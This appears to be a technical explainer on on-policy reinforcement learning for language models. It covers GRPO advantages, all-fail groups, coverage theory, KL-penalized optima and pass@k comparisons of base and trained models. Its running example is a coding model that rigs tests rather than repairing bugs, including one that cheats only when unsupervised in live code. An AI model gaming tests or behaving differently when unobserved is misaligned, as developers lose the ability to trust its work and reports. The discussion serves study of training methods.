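# Can on-policy reinforcement learning correct behaviors the policy never samples?

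## How on-policy reinforcement learning works and what "never samples" means

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then shape its behavior in a stage called post-training. Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods of post-training. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring system rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The training is on-policy if the responses come from the model in its current state, and off-policy if they come from people, other models or an older version of the same model.

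A large part of on-policy training's appeal is that it gives a model feedback on the mistakes it actually makes. But it also makes what the model can learn depend on what it already does. For example, a coding model might almost always rig the tests when asked to fix a bug. Its developers want to reward honest repairs, but if the model attempts one only once in a million tries, batch after batch of training will contain only rigged tests, with no honest repair to reward.

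### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to each prompt x. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy, and the reward r is its score.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a loop in which the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the policy is penalized for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the starting model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that replaces the reward model with a program. The program checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise.

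Training tries to raise the average reward J, which for one prompt is the sum over all responses of π(y | x) · r(y). Differentiating that sum with respect to the weights, and using the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, gives

∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇log π(y | x)

The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable, and the reward sets how far to move them. Each term in the sum is weighted by π(y | x), so the sum is an average over the policy's own rollouts, and a trainer can estimate it by averaging over a few sampled responses. REINFORCE, an early algorithm by Williams, subtracts a baseline b from the reward, so the multiplier becomes r − b, which is called the advantage. The update makes rollouts with rewards above the baseline more probable and those with rewards below it less probable. The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities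 sum to one and so the extra term averages to zero, but a good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy.

The exact gradient weights each response by π(y | x), so a response with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of one in a million. In almost any sample of practical size, that response does not appear and so contributes nothing to the estimated gradient.

Real training runs depart slightly from the derivation. They often take one to four gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts, so the later steps use data from a slightly outdated policy. This hardly matters here, because a policy from a few steps ago fails to sample much the same behaviors as the current one. By contrast, direct preference optimization, an off-policy method, usually learns from stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which can include text the model would never have written.

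### One update on eight rollouts

Much recent work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a critic, a separate network that predicts the reward and so supplies the baseline. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, GRPO drops the critic and estimates the baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. Rollout i in the group gets the advantage

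Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the coding model makes eight attempts at one bug. The third is an honest repair and earns 1, while the other seven rig the tests and earn 0. Assume the checker can tell the difference, which is itself a hard problem. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the honest repair gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each rigged attempt gets −0.125 / 0.33, or about −0.38. The trainer multiplies the gradient of every token in a rollout by that rollout's advantage, averages over the group and takes a step. This makes honest repairs more probable on this prompt and the seven rigged attempts less probable.

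GRPO reinforces a rollout especially strongly when it is the only success in its group. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with all-or-nothing rewards, a successful rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. In a group of eight, that advantage is 2.65 with one success, 1 with four and 0.38 with seven. Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, which lowers the lone success's advantage to 0.875.

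Even so, one success is not enough to make a rare response common. GRPO uses PPO's clipping rule, which switches off the gradient once an update has raised the probability of a sampled response by a set fraction, often 20%. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) use this rule to roughly estimate that an update early in training raises the chance of success from p to about 1.2p. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 would become 1.2 in 10,000. Many implementations clip each token separately, which allows a bigger jump over a long response, but the probability still generally grows through repeated small multiplications, so the policy has to keep sampling the good response for the gains to compound.

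### When all eight fail

If all eight attempts rig the tests, every reward is 0, so the mean and every difference from it are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, and implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, shows that the advantage in this case is exactly 0, because it is 0 divided by a small positive number. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that leaving out the division does not help either, since the differences are 0 at any scale.

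The loss of information can be considerable. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) examines a real group of eight failed rollouts on a programming problem. Four reached the 8,192-token limit without calling the available code interpreter, and a fifth was cut off after a single failed call. The other three used the interpreter up to the eight-turn limit and settled on an algorithm with a specific flaw. GRPO assigned all eight an advantage of zero, although a human tutor could have explained how the failures differed.

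A zero advantage does not quite mean that nothing happens. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, are careful to limit their own proof to the part of the update that depends on reward. Three other influences can remain:

- Many recipes include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy. The reference is usually the model as it stood before training, so if that model was the one rigging tests, the penalty pulls back toward rigging tests. RLVR recipes often leave it out.
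- Some recipes add an entropy bonus, which favors randomness for its own sake. It may make an honest repair more likely by accident, but it favors any other unusual response just as much.
- All prompts share the same weights, so a success on one prompt can change behavior on another.

The last of these is the most promising. Ellison and colleagues ran GRPO on 512 math problems from a pool of 17,398 and then scored the whole pool again. Pass rates rose on some problems that the model had almost always failed, although training used only 3% of the pool. Four rollouts per problem is a noisy measure, but among the hardest third of problems, those forecast to do best later produced groups with both successes and failures 47% of the time, against 29% for the rest. A group in which every rollout fails provides no training signal for its own prompt, but the model may still improve on that prompt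 by learning from others.

The exact zero also depends on the baseline and the reward. A baseline averaged over many prompts would be above zero, so eight failures would all get negative advantages and become less probable, but the update would still carry no information about which other response should replace them. A reward model rarely gives eight responses exactly the same score, so even eight bad responses usually produce an update. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, trivial differences between their scores become full-sized advantages, and the policy moves toward whichever bad response scored highest.

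All-fail groups are common in ordinary training. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 35% of prompts produced them in runs with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In Ellison and colleagues' plain GRPO runs, between 37% and 53% of groups contained both outcomes, and the rest were all failures or all successes.

### How often a group carries a signal

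Let p be the probability that one rollout succeeds, adding up the probabilities of all the responses that would count as a success. If the G rollouts in a group are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G and all succeed with probability p^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group, the only kind in which an all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO anything to work with:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

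The chance of a mixed group is highest at p = 0.5. For groups of eight, at least 83.2% are mixed when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, according to *DRIFT* (2026). When p is small, the formula reduces to roughly G × p, so the signal shrinks in proportion to the success rate.

| Success probability p | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | One mixed group in about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 1.8 |
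| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 125,000 |

Larger groups raise the chance of sampling the behavior only in proportion to their size. At p = 0.0001, going from 8 rollouts to 16 raises it from one in 1,250 groups to one in 625, but doubles the compute per group.

The main math run of Ellison and colleagues went through its 17,398 problems eight times with eight rollouts each time, which makes 64 rollouts per problem and about 1.1 million in all. If each rollout on a problem succeeds with probability p = 0.0001, the chance of seeing at least one success in 64 tries is 0.6%. If every problem had that success rate, the whole run would produce about 111 successes, and at p = 0.000001 about one. It therefore matters a lot whether the desired behavior is one general habit, such as not rigging tests, or thousands of unrelated skills. A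 general habit could in principle spread from successes on a handful of prompts, while each unrelated skill would have to be learned from its own 64 rollouts.

### Zero, tiny and unobserved

A language model almost never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Exponentials are positive, so every token gets a positive probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it is also positive, though often very small.

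Probabilities of exactly zero come from the rules for sampling from the model. Some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens before each draw. Length limits also create zeros. The math run just described stopped every response at 3,072 tokens, so a solution that needed 4,000 could not occur. *Max Out GRPO* (2026) points out that no amount of sampling extracts a signal in such cases. When the success rate is just above zero, a signal exists but is negligible under finite sampling. Cai and colleagues prove that moving p from zero to any positive value makes a mixed group possible, but in practice a p of one in a trillion is as good as zero for a run of a million rollouts. "Never samples" is therefore best read as "does not sample within the budget."

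"Never samples" also has to refer to a kind of behavior. Any particular 200-word answer is so improbable that the model will almost certainly never write it twice, but reinforcement learning still works because there are countless other ways to write a good answer. The relevant p is the total probability of all of them. Theorists use the term "coverage" for the probability that the base model, the model before this training, gives to the responses that training should reach.

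If n independent tries all fail, one can say with 95% confidence only that p, the chance of success on each try, is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. It comes from setting the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5%, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or very nearly 3/n when n is large. For 256 failures, Cai and colleagues calculate an exact bound of 1.16%. At that rate, about one in 11 groups of eight would contain both successes and failures, which is enough to train on. But 256 failures are also compatible with a rate of one in a billion. After a single group of eight failures, p could still be as high as 31%. Showing that a behavior is rarer than one in a million takes about three million tries without a success.

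Researchers commonly report such measurements as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses succeeds. If each response to a prompt succeeds with probability p, pass@k for that prompt is 1 − (1 − p)^k. He and colleagues note that when pass@k is high, a group of k rollouts is likely to contain a response that earns reward. But published figures are usually averages over a benchmark, and an average of 50% may mean that the model almost always solves half the problems and almost never solves the rest.

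### Installing a good response and removing a bad one

The question of whether on-policy training can correct behaviors the policy never samples has two readings. In the first, the policy never samples the good response. The coding model gets the right prompts in training but rigs the tests every time, so it never produces the honest repair its developers want to train in. Everything above about all-fail groups applies to this case.

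In the other reading, the policy never samples the bad response during training. A model might repair bugs honestly on every training prompt and rig tests only in a setting that the training does not include, such as when it works unsupervised in a company's live code. Its training groups then contain only successes, so by the same formula their advantages are zero, and there is no bad response to penalize.

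The remedy depends on why the bad response is missing. If the model rigs tests on the training prompts once in 10,000 rollouts, about one group in 1,250 will contain a case, and that rollout will get an advantage of −2.65, the negative of what the lone success gets, so more sampling will find more cases to correct. If the bad behavior depends on a situation that no training prompt presents, more sampling is close to useless, because the probability that matters is π(y | x) for an x that never comes up. Developers then have to find prompts that bring the behavior out, or rely on honesty in training carrying over to situations outside it.

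## What theory says about learning from rare responses

A rare response is slow to learn even when the trainer doesn't have to sample it. If a trainer could compute the policy gradient exactly, as if it had scored every possible response, a good response would contribute to every update, however improbable it was. It would still take a very long time to become common.

### Two responses and exact gradients

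Take a single prompt on which the coding model can either repair the bug honestly, for a reward of 1, or rig the tests, for a reward of 0. The model holds a score, or logit, for each response, and the softmax turns the two logits into probabilities p and 1 − p. The average reward is then simply p. Its gradient is p(1 − p) for the honest logit and −p(1 − p) for the rigged one, so the gap between them grows at a rate of 2p(1 − p). The probability in turn moves by p(1 − p) for each unit of the gap. Multiplying the two gives

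dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

where t is the step size times the number of steps. A small p slows things down twice: the gradient weights the honest response by its own probability, and the softmax curve is nearly flat close to zero. For small p the equation is roughly dp/dt = 2p², and its solution is 1/p₀ − 1/p = 2t, where p₀ is the starting probability. Reaching even odds takes about 1/(2p₀) units of time, and half of that goes on the first doubling.

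Supervised training on a copy of the honest response raises log p instead of p. This removes one factor of p from the growth rate, leaving dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)², so p grows exponentially from the start.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 50% by exact policy gradient | Time to reach 50% by supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 5.1 |
| 0.000001 | 500,013 | 7.4 |

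GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In groups of eight with a small p, this makes the expected update about three times as large, but the update remains proportional to p.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou et al., 2023) proves a related result for any neural network that produces tokens through a softmax, provided rewards are bounded. The size of the expected gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times STD^(2/3), where STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own responses. The constant grows with response length and with how sensitive the logits are to the weights. The bound is loose. With a pass-or-fail reward and p equal to one in a million, STD is 0.001 and STD^(2/3) is 0.01, whereas the gradient in the two-response case is about a millionth.

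Razin and colleagues prove a sharper result under stronger assumptions: linear models, inputs that do not overlap and a small learning rate. Under these assumptions, reinforcement learning takes time of at least order 1/STD², which is about 1/p for a rare success, while supervised training takes time of order log(1/STD). They also tested the claim on small image and text classifiers, which have few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first trained each classifier to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded a label outside that set. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in reasonable time, whereas supervised training did so quickly.

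### Slow escape with more responses

A third response can make matters worse, because a mediocre response that is already fairly common may grow faster than the best one. For a policy with a separate logit for every response, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for response a as

π(a) · (r(a) − average reward)

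One of their examples has three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the average reward is 0.149. Each response gets a push equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.01 × 0.851, or about 0.009, for the best response and 0.05 × 0.751, or about 0.038, for the second-best. The second-best response becomes dominant, and the policy needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. Swapping the first two starting probabilities makes convergence fast.

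Mei and colleagues also proved that such a policy always converges to the best response. After t steps, the shortfall in reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best response's lowest probability during training. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a step size of 0.4 and rewards between 0 and 1. If c is one in a million, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible shortfall, until t reaches a trillion.

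That is an upper limit, so the true time could be much shorter. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved a lower limit in a follow-up from the same year, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. For any step size up to 1, there are starting policies from which exact gradients need at least C/(Δ · p₀) steps to get away from a suboptimal response, where Δ is the reward gap between the best response and the next best, p₀ is the best response's starting probability and C is a positive constant. This is the same 1/p scaling as in the two-response calculation. Larger steps and normalized gradients did not reliably help, even in simple problems.

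Most of this slowness comes from the factor π(a) in the gradient, which mirror descent removes. Mirror descent multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its reward times the step size, then renormalizes. In the two-response case, it would raise the probability of the honest repair from one in a million to one half in about 14 units of time. But it requires the reward of every response, including those that nobody has sampled. A trainer who has to estimate rewards from rollouts still needs about a million of them to see the first success.

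Learning can be far slower on tasks with many steps. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain of states, each with at most three actions, in which learning at one state is delayed until earlier ones have been learned. The time needed at each main state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed two states before. The total is more than exponential in the effective length of the task, even with exact gradients and a policy that starts out uniform. They designed the chain to be hard, and their result assumes a separate logit for every action in every state and a small step size. It shows how slow plain policy gradient can be and is not an estimate for language models.

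### What a KL penalty makes optimal

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. This objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives it in a few lines, by setting the derivative for each response to zero while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

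Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered results that control theorists had published in the 2000s.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the only outcomes are success, which earns 1, and failure, which earns 0, the formula makes the optimal log-odds of success equal to the reference log-odds plus 1/β. Suppose the reference model repairs the bug honestly once in a million tries. At β = 0.1 the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which gives a success rate of 2.2%. At β = 0.05 the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the success rate is 99.8%.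 Success and failure are equally likely at β ≈ 0.072.

Halving β therefore changes the optimal policy from one that still rigs the tests 98% of the time to one that almost never does. But the formula only describes the policy that maximizes the objective, and training has to reach it from the reference policy. With exact gradients, the penalty multiplies the growth of the logit gap by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference, so it never speeds up that movement. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy succeeds 99.8% of the time, but a training run still needs about a million rollouts to sample its first success.

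The target also keeps the relative proportions of responses that earn the same reward. If one kind of honest repair is a thousand times as common as another in the reference model, and both earn 1, it stays a thousand times as common at the optimum. Actual training may not preserve these proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a qualitative argument that when β is small and the model cannot represent the target exactly, optimization tends to settle on a few correct outputs, because putting all the probability on one answer is easier than matching a broad distribution.

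Reversing the KL divergence greatly changes the target. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also solves the objective with the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference gives. At β = 0.1, if the reference succeeds one time in a million, the paper's formula gives a success rate of about 90%, compared with 2.2% under the usual reverse KL penalty.

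### Coverage and the cost of search

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how much searching a good starting model saves. The paper counts reward queries, each of which scores a response, separately from sampling queries, each of which draws one. The distinction matters when scoring takes a lot of work, for instance when a person has to read the answer.

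Their policies are linear softmax policies, which multiply the reference probability of a response by exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β), where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ is a list of d weights that training adjusts. This resembles training only the last layer of a network. They also assume that the features and weights are bounded and that some policy of this form is optimal for the KL-penalized objective.

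The central quantity is the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts and responses

The coefficient measures roughly how many draws from the reference model a trainer needs before a high-reward response appears. It is at most exp(R_max / β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. In the one-in-a-million case, it is about 998,000 at β = 0.05 and about 21,600 at β = 0.1. It is smaller at the higher β, even though the honest repair is no easier to find, because the target contains the repair only 2.2% of the time, so missing it matters less.

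Passive exploration means sampling from the current policy and hoping that something good comes up. For one passive method, online DPO, a 2024 result by Xie and colleagues gives a lower bound on the number of reward queries in the worst case, of the order of

min{C_cov, exp(R_max / β)}

The bound assumes a fixed number of features and a fixed accuracy. The same difficulty should arise in GRPO, which also samples from its current policy without a novelty bonus, although the bound was not proved for GRPO.

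Active exploration seeks out informative responses. XPO, a variant of online DPO with an exploration bonus, needs on the order of d²/ε² reward queries, up to a logarithmic factor, to get within ε of the optimum. This number does not depend on coverage because of the linear structure. All responses share the same d weights, so scoring a modest number of well-chosen responses can reveal the weights and predict the reward of unscored responses.

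Knowing that a response would be good is not the same as being able to produce it, though. Foster and colleagues prove this for a class of problems in which θ lies in a ball of radius 1, rewards differ by at most 1, C_cov is at most some number C and there are Y possible responses. On the hardest problems in that class, any algorithm must either make at least Y/8 reward queries, which amounts to checking a sizable share of everything the model could write, or make a number of sampling queries of at least the order of

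min{exp(β²d / 2), exp(1 / (2β)), C}

In the proof, a single prompt has one good response that the algorithm must find. The algorithm can search through possible weights until it finds a policy that favors that response, which takes a number of tries exponential in d, or it can sample from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about C_cov draws. The result holds even if the algorithm can sample from every policy in the class.

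Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, is close to optimal on both measures. It draws many responses from the reference model but requests a reward score only when a response's features differ enough from those of responses already scored. The number of reward queries therefore depends on d, not on coverage, but the number of draws still grows with C_cov.

SpannerSampling filters draws from the reference model instead of sampling directly from a trained policy, and this seems to be necessary in the worst case. A further theorem shows that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm that explores only by sampling from linear softmax policies can use few reward queries and also run in time polynomial in d and exp(1/β). This includes any method that changes only the training objective.

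Exploring token by token can greatly reduce the number of responses an algorithm must draw. Suppose a good response takes 20 steps, and the reference model makes the right choice half the time at each step. The whole response has a probability of about one in a million, but the probability of the right choice at each step needs at most to double. Foster and colleagues define a token-level coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the optimal and reference probabilities of a single next token. This coefficient can be 2 when C_cov is 2²⁰. Their multi-turn algorithm works backward from the last step, returning to informative partial responses and learning which continuations lead to reward. The number of draws it needs is polynomial in the token-level coefficient.

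This requires the extra assumption that the optimal policy is itself a linear softmax at every step, which does not follow from a linear reward. It also depends on which steps are unlikely. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an honest repair but does everything after that reliably, the token-level coefficient is also about a million.

### The base model barrier

Foster and colleagues measure coverage by the worst case over prompts and responses. But a model may cover most prompts well and a few hardly at all. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) ask how far reinforcement learning can lower such a model's average error.

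In their model, a response has N tokens, each with k options, and training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. The main assumption is that some weight vector of length 1 scores every correct next token above any alternative by a margin of at least γ, given that all earlier tokens are correct. The policy class therefore contains a perfect policy, and the only issue is how hard it is to find. The outcome reward is 1 for the complete correct response and 0 for anything else.

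They describe the base model by its likelihood quantile Q(ε), the ε-quantile, over prompts, of the probability it gives to the correct response. If Q(0.05) is one in a million, then on about 5% of prompts the base model gives the correct response a probability of one in a million or less. To bring the average error down to ε, a version of policy gradient needs a number of reward queries of the order of

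(1 / Q(ε) + 1 / ε) / γ²

ignoring logarithmic factors. The version they analyze samples once from the current policy and, if that fails, keeps drawing from an even mixture of the base model and uniformly random text. The random text caps 1/Q(ε) at k^N, the number of possible responses. It also makes the algorithm partly off-policy. They report that fully on-policy training behaves in the same way but with a slower guaranteed rate.

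A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. It assumes a margin below 1/N, a small target error and at least k/γ² features. Under these assumptions, there are base models for which any learner that uses outcome rewards needs about 1/(Q(ε)γ²) queries on some set of prompts. If the base model is no better than random on more than a fraction ε of prompts, the number of queries is exponential in the length of the response.

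Better pretraining does not easily remove this barrier. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labeled examples, any pretraining method that produces a model of this kind can leave Q(ε) at or below k^−N on some problem. With many more examples than that, ordinary supervised training already achieves an error of about ε, which leaves little for outcome rewards to improve.

Learning takes far fewer queries if a process reward indicates after each token whether the response so far is correct. The learner can then try tokens at one position until one passes, keep it and move on. For a response of N tokens with k options for each, the worst-case number of queries falls from about k^N to about N × k, apart from the other terms. With N = 128 and k = 32, k^N is about 5 × 10¹⁹² and N × k is 4,096.

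Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu ran a synthetic experiment with prompts from 32 clusters. On four of these clusters, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 steps of on-policy training with batches of 1,024, the average probability of the correct response on these four was still about zero under outcome rewards, but it rose under process rewards. Clusters with higher starting probabilities improved under outcome rewards as well.

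Their evidence from real models is weaker. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 math problems from Qwen3-8B, which is post-trained, and from its base model. The post-trained model did better across most of the difficulty range, but both scored zero on the hardest problems. Zero successes in 64 tries is compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6%, so this does not show that the correct answers were out of reach.

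Two of the assumptions probably make the barrier look higher and the remedy look easier than they are in practice. The first is that only one response is correct, in which case the chance of success tends to shrink exponentially with length. An honest repair can take countless forms, and its total probability may depend mostly on a few early decisions. The second is that the process reward scores every partial response perfectly. Developers often estimate the value of a partial solution by letting the model finish it many times, and *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that if nearly all of those attempts also fail, the estimates are all zero and the signal disappears again. Experiments with partial credit, described in a later section, test how much of the process reward's benefit remains.

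### Where penalized probability goes

When a baseline averaged over many prompts makes failed rollouts less probable, the probability they lose shifts to other responses. Could penalizing bad responses enough eventually lead the policy to produce the good one?

Suppose the model rigs the tests in the usual way (A) with probability 0.9, hard-codes the expected outputs (B) with probability 0.0999, and fixes the bug honestly (C) with probability 0.0001. If only A's logit is lowered until A's probability is 0.1, the softmax raises B and C in proportion to their existing probabilities. Each becomes nine times as likely, so B rises to about 0.899 and C to 0.0009. The model still cheats almost every time, but now mostly by hard-coding the outputs.

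A real gradient step favors B even more. When a rollout of A gets a negative advantage, the update lowers A's logit and raises every other response's logit in proportion to that response's current probability, so B's logit rises 999 times as much as C's. Penalties on later rollouts of B then move most of the probability back to A. Averaged over many failures, these changes nearly cancel. The remainder raises C's logit at a rate proportional to C's probability, so learning starts slowly, as in the two-response case.

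Penalties work much better when most of the alternatives are good. If honest repair were the only alternative to A, cutting the probability of A to 0.1 would raise that of honest repair to 0.9. Training a model to stop using one particular phrase is roughly similar, since almost any other wording will do. When a good response needs a specific skill or a long series of correct choices, penalizing one failure mostly makes other failures more likely.

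### Shared parameters

Much of the pessimism so far comes from tabular analysis, which gives every response to every prompt its own logit. Rewarding one response then cannot help another that the policy has never sampled. In a neural network all responses depend on the same weights. To a first approximation, a step of size η on a sampled response y with advantage A changes the log-probability of some other response y′, possibly to a different prompt x′, by

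η · A · ⟨∇log π(y′ | x′), ∇log π(y | x)⟩

If the two gradients point in similar directions, rewarding y also raises y′, whether or not y′ has ever appeared in a rollout.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out a case where this gets a model past the barrier. The task is to apply a sequence of L operations to a starting state and report the final state. The model, a one-layer transformer, can already carry out each operation perfectly but has to learn which one to attend to at each step. Only a correct final answer earns a reward. The operations come from a mathematical group chosen so that a wrong order almost never gives the right result.

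Short sequences are learnable from such rewards. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so training on long sequences alone makes almost no progress. When training mixes lengths, the model first learns from the short problems. It learns an attention pattern that longer problems also use, so it begins to solve slightly longer ones and can then learn from those.

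Practice on short problems can greatly improve a model's success on long ones. If a model gets each step right half the time, it solves a 4-step problem about 6% of the time and a 20-step problem about once in a million tries. If practice on the short problems raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it will solve about 36% of the 20-step problems, even if it has never sampled a correct solution to one before.

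The relay depends on there being no large gaps in difficulty. Huang and colleagues prove that progress is steady if each level is only a constant factor longer than the last. After a large jump, training plateaus for a long time before suddenly improving. In their experiments on multiplying numbers of different lengths, training on a full range of lengths also gave steady progress. When training used only a few widely spaced lengths, the model failed to solve the harder problems for long periods, and sometimes for the whole run.

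Sharing parameters does not by itself avoid the lower bounds in the previous sections, because those bounds already allow for it. Foster and colleagues let all responses share d weights, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu let all prompts share them. Their bounds describe the hardest problems in each class, whereas the relay works on problems where the policy happens to learn from an easy success what a hard one requires.

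Sharing parameters can also do harm, since rewarding one response may lower the probability of a better one. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) constructs a small problem in which the responses share two parameters. From some starting points, every exact gradient step increases a parameter that raises the probability of the second response relative to the best one. Training from those points never finds the best response, whereas exact gradients would eventually find it from any start if each response had its own logit.

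## Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning

Theory leaves open how often real training runs get past the barrier, because that depends on how far success on easy prompts carries over to hard ones. Most of the evidence comes from giving the same questions to a base model and to the version trained with RLVR, sampling each model many times, and recording which questions each ever answers correctly. If RLVR only makes existing successes more reliable, an effect known as sharpening, the trained model should do much better on one attempt but solve no more questions than the base model when both get hundreds. If RLVR creates new abilities, the trained model should still solve more questions with hundreds of attempts.

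The usual measure is pass@k. Making only k attempts gives a noisy figure, so evaluators draw a larger number of samples, n, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random pick of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in 256 samples gives a pass@16 of 16/256, or 6.25%.

A model can gain accuracy while losing coverage. Suppose a base model answers each of ten questions correctly 5% of the time. After training, it answers six of them correctly 80% of the time and the other four never. Its accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 48%. But with 18 attempts per question, both models solve about six questions, and with 256, the base model solves all ten while the trained model still solves six.

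### Base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Both versions of each model got the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models solved more questions on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

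The trained models solved few problems that their base models could not. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a block of programming problems, another trained model solved one problem that its base model had failed, but failed four that its base model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 math problems, and tested it as training went on:

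| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. However, the losses were small compared with the gains in accuracy, and at 150 steps there was almost no loss.

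Replications from 2026 found small effects in the same direction. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a 30-question test, that drop would equal one question.

Yue and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the base model can already produce every line of reasoning the trained model uses. They rely partly on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model. But this test covered only two problems, and a small difference in perplexity can mean a large difference in the probability of a whole response. Over 1,000 tokens, a perplexity of 1.3 instead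 of 1.2 makes a response more than 10³⁴ times less probable.

### Gains and losses question by question

An average score can also stay the same when a model starts solving ten questions and stops solving ten others. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore sort every question into one of four categories: preserved (both the base and trained models solve it at least once), gained (only the trained model does), lost (only the base model does) and never solved. For most models, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per math question and 1,024 or 2,048 per question on other subjects. They drew up to 16,384 on some puzzles. They tested the last two models below only on math questions, and drew only 256 samples per question for OLMo-2.

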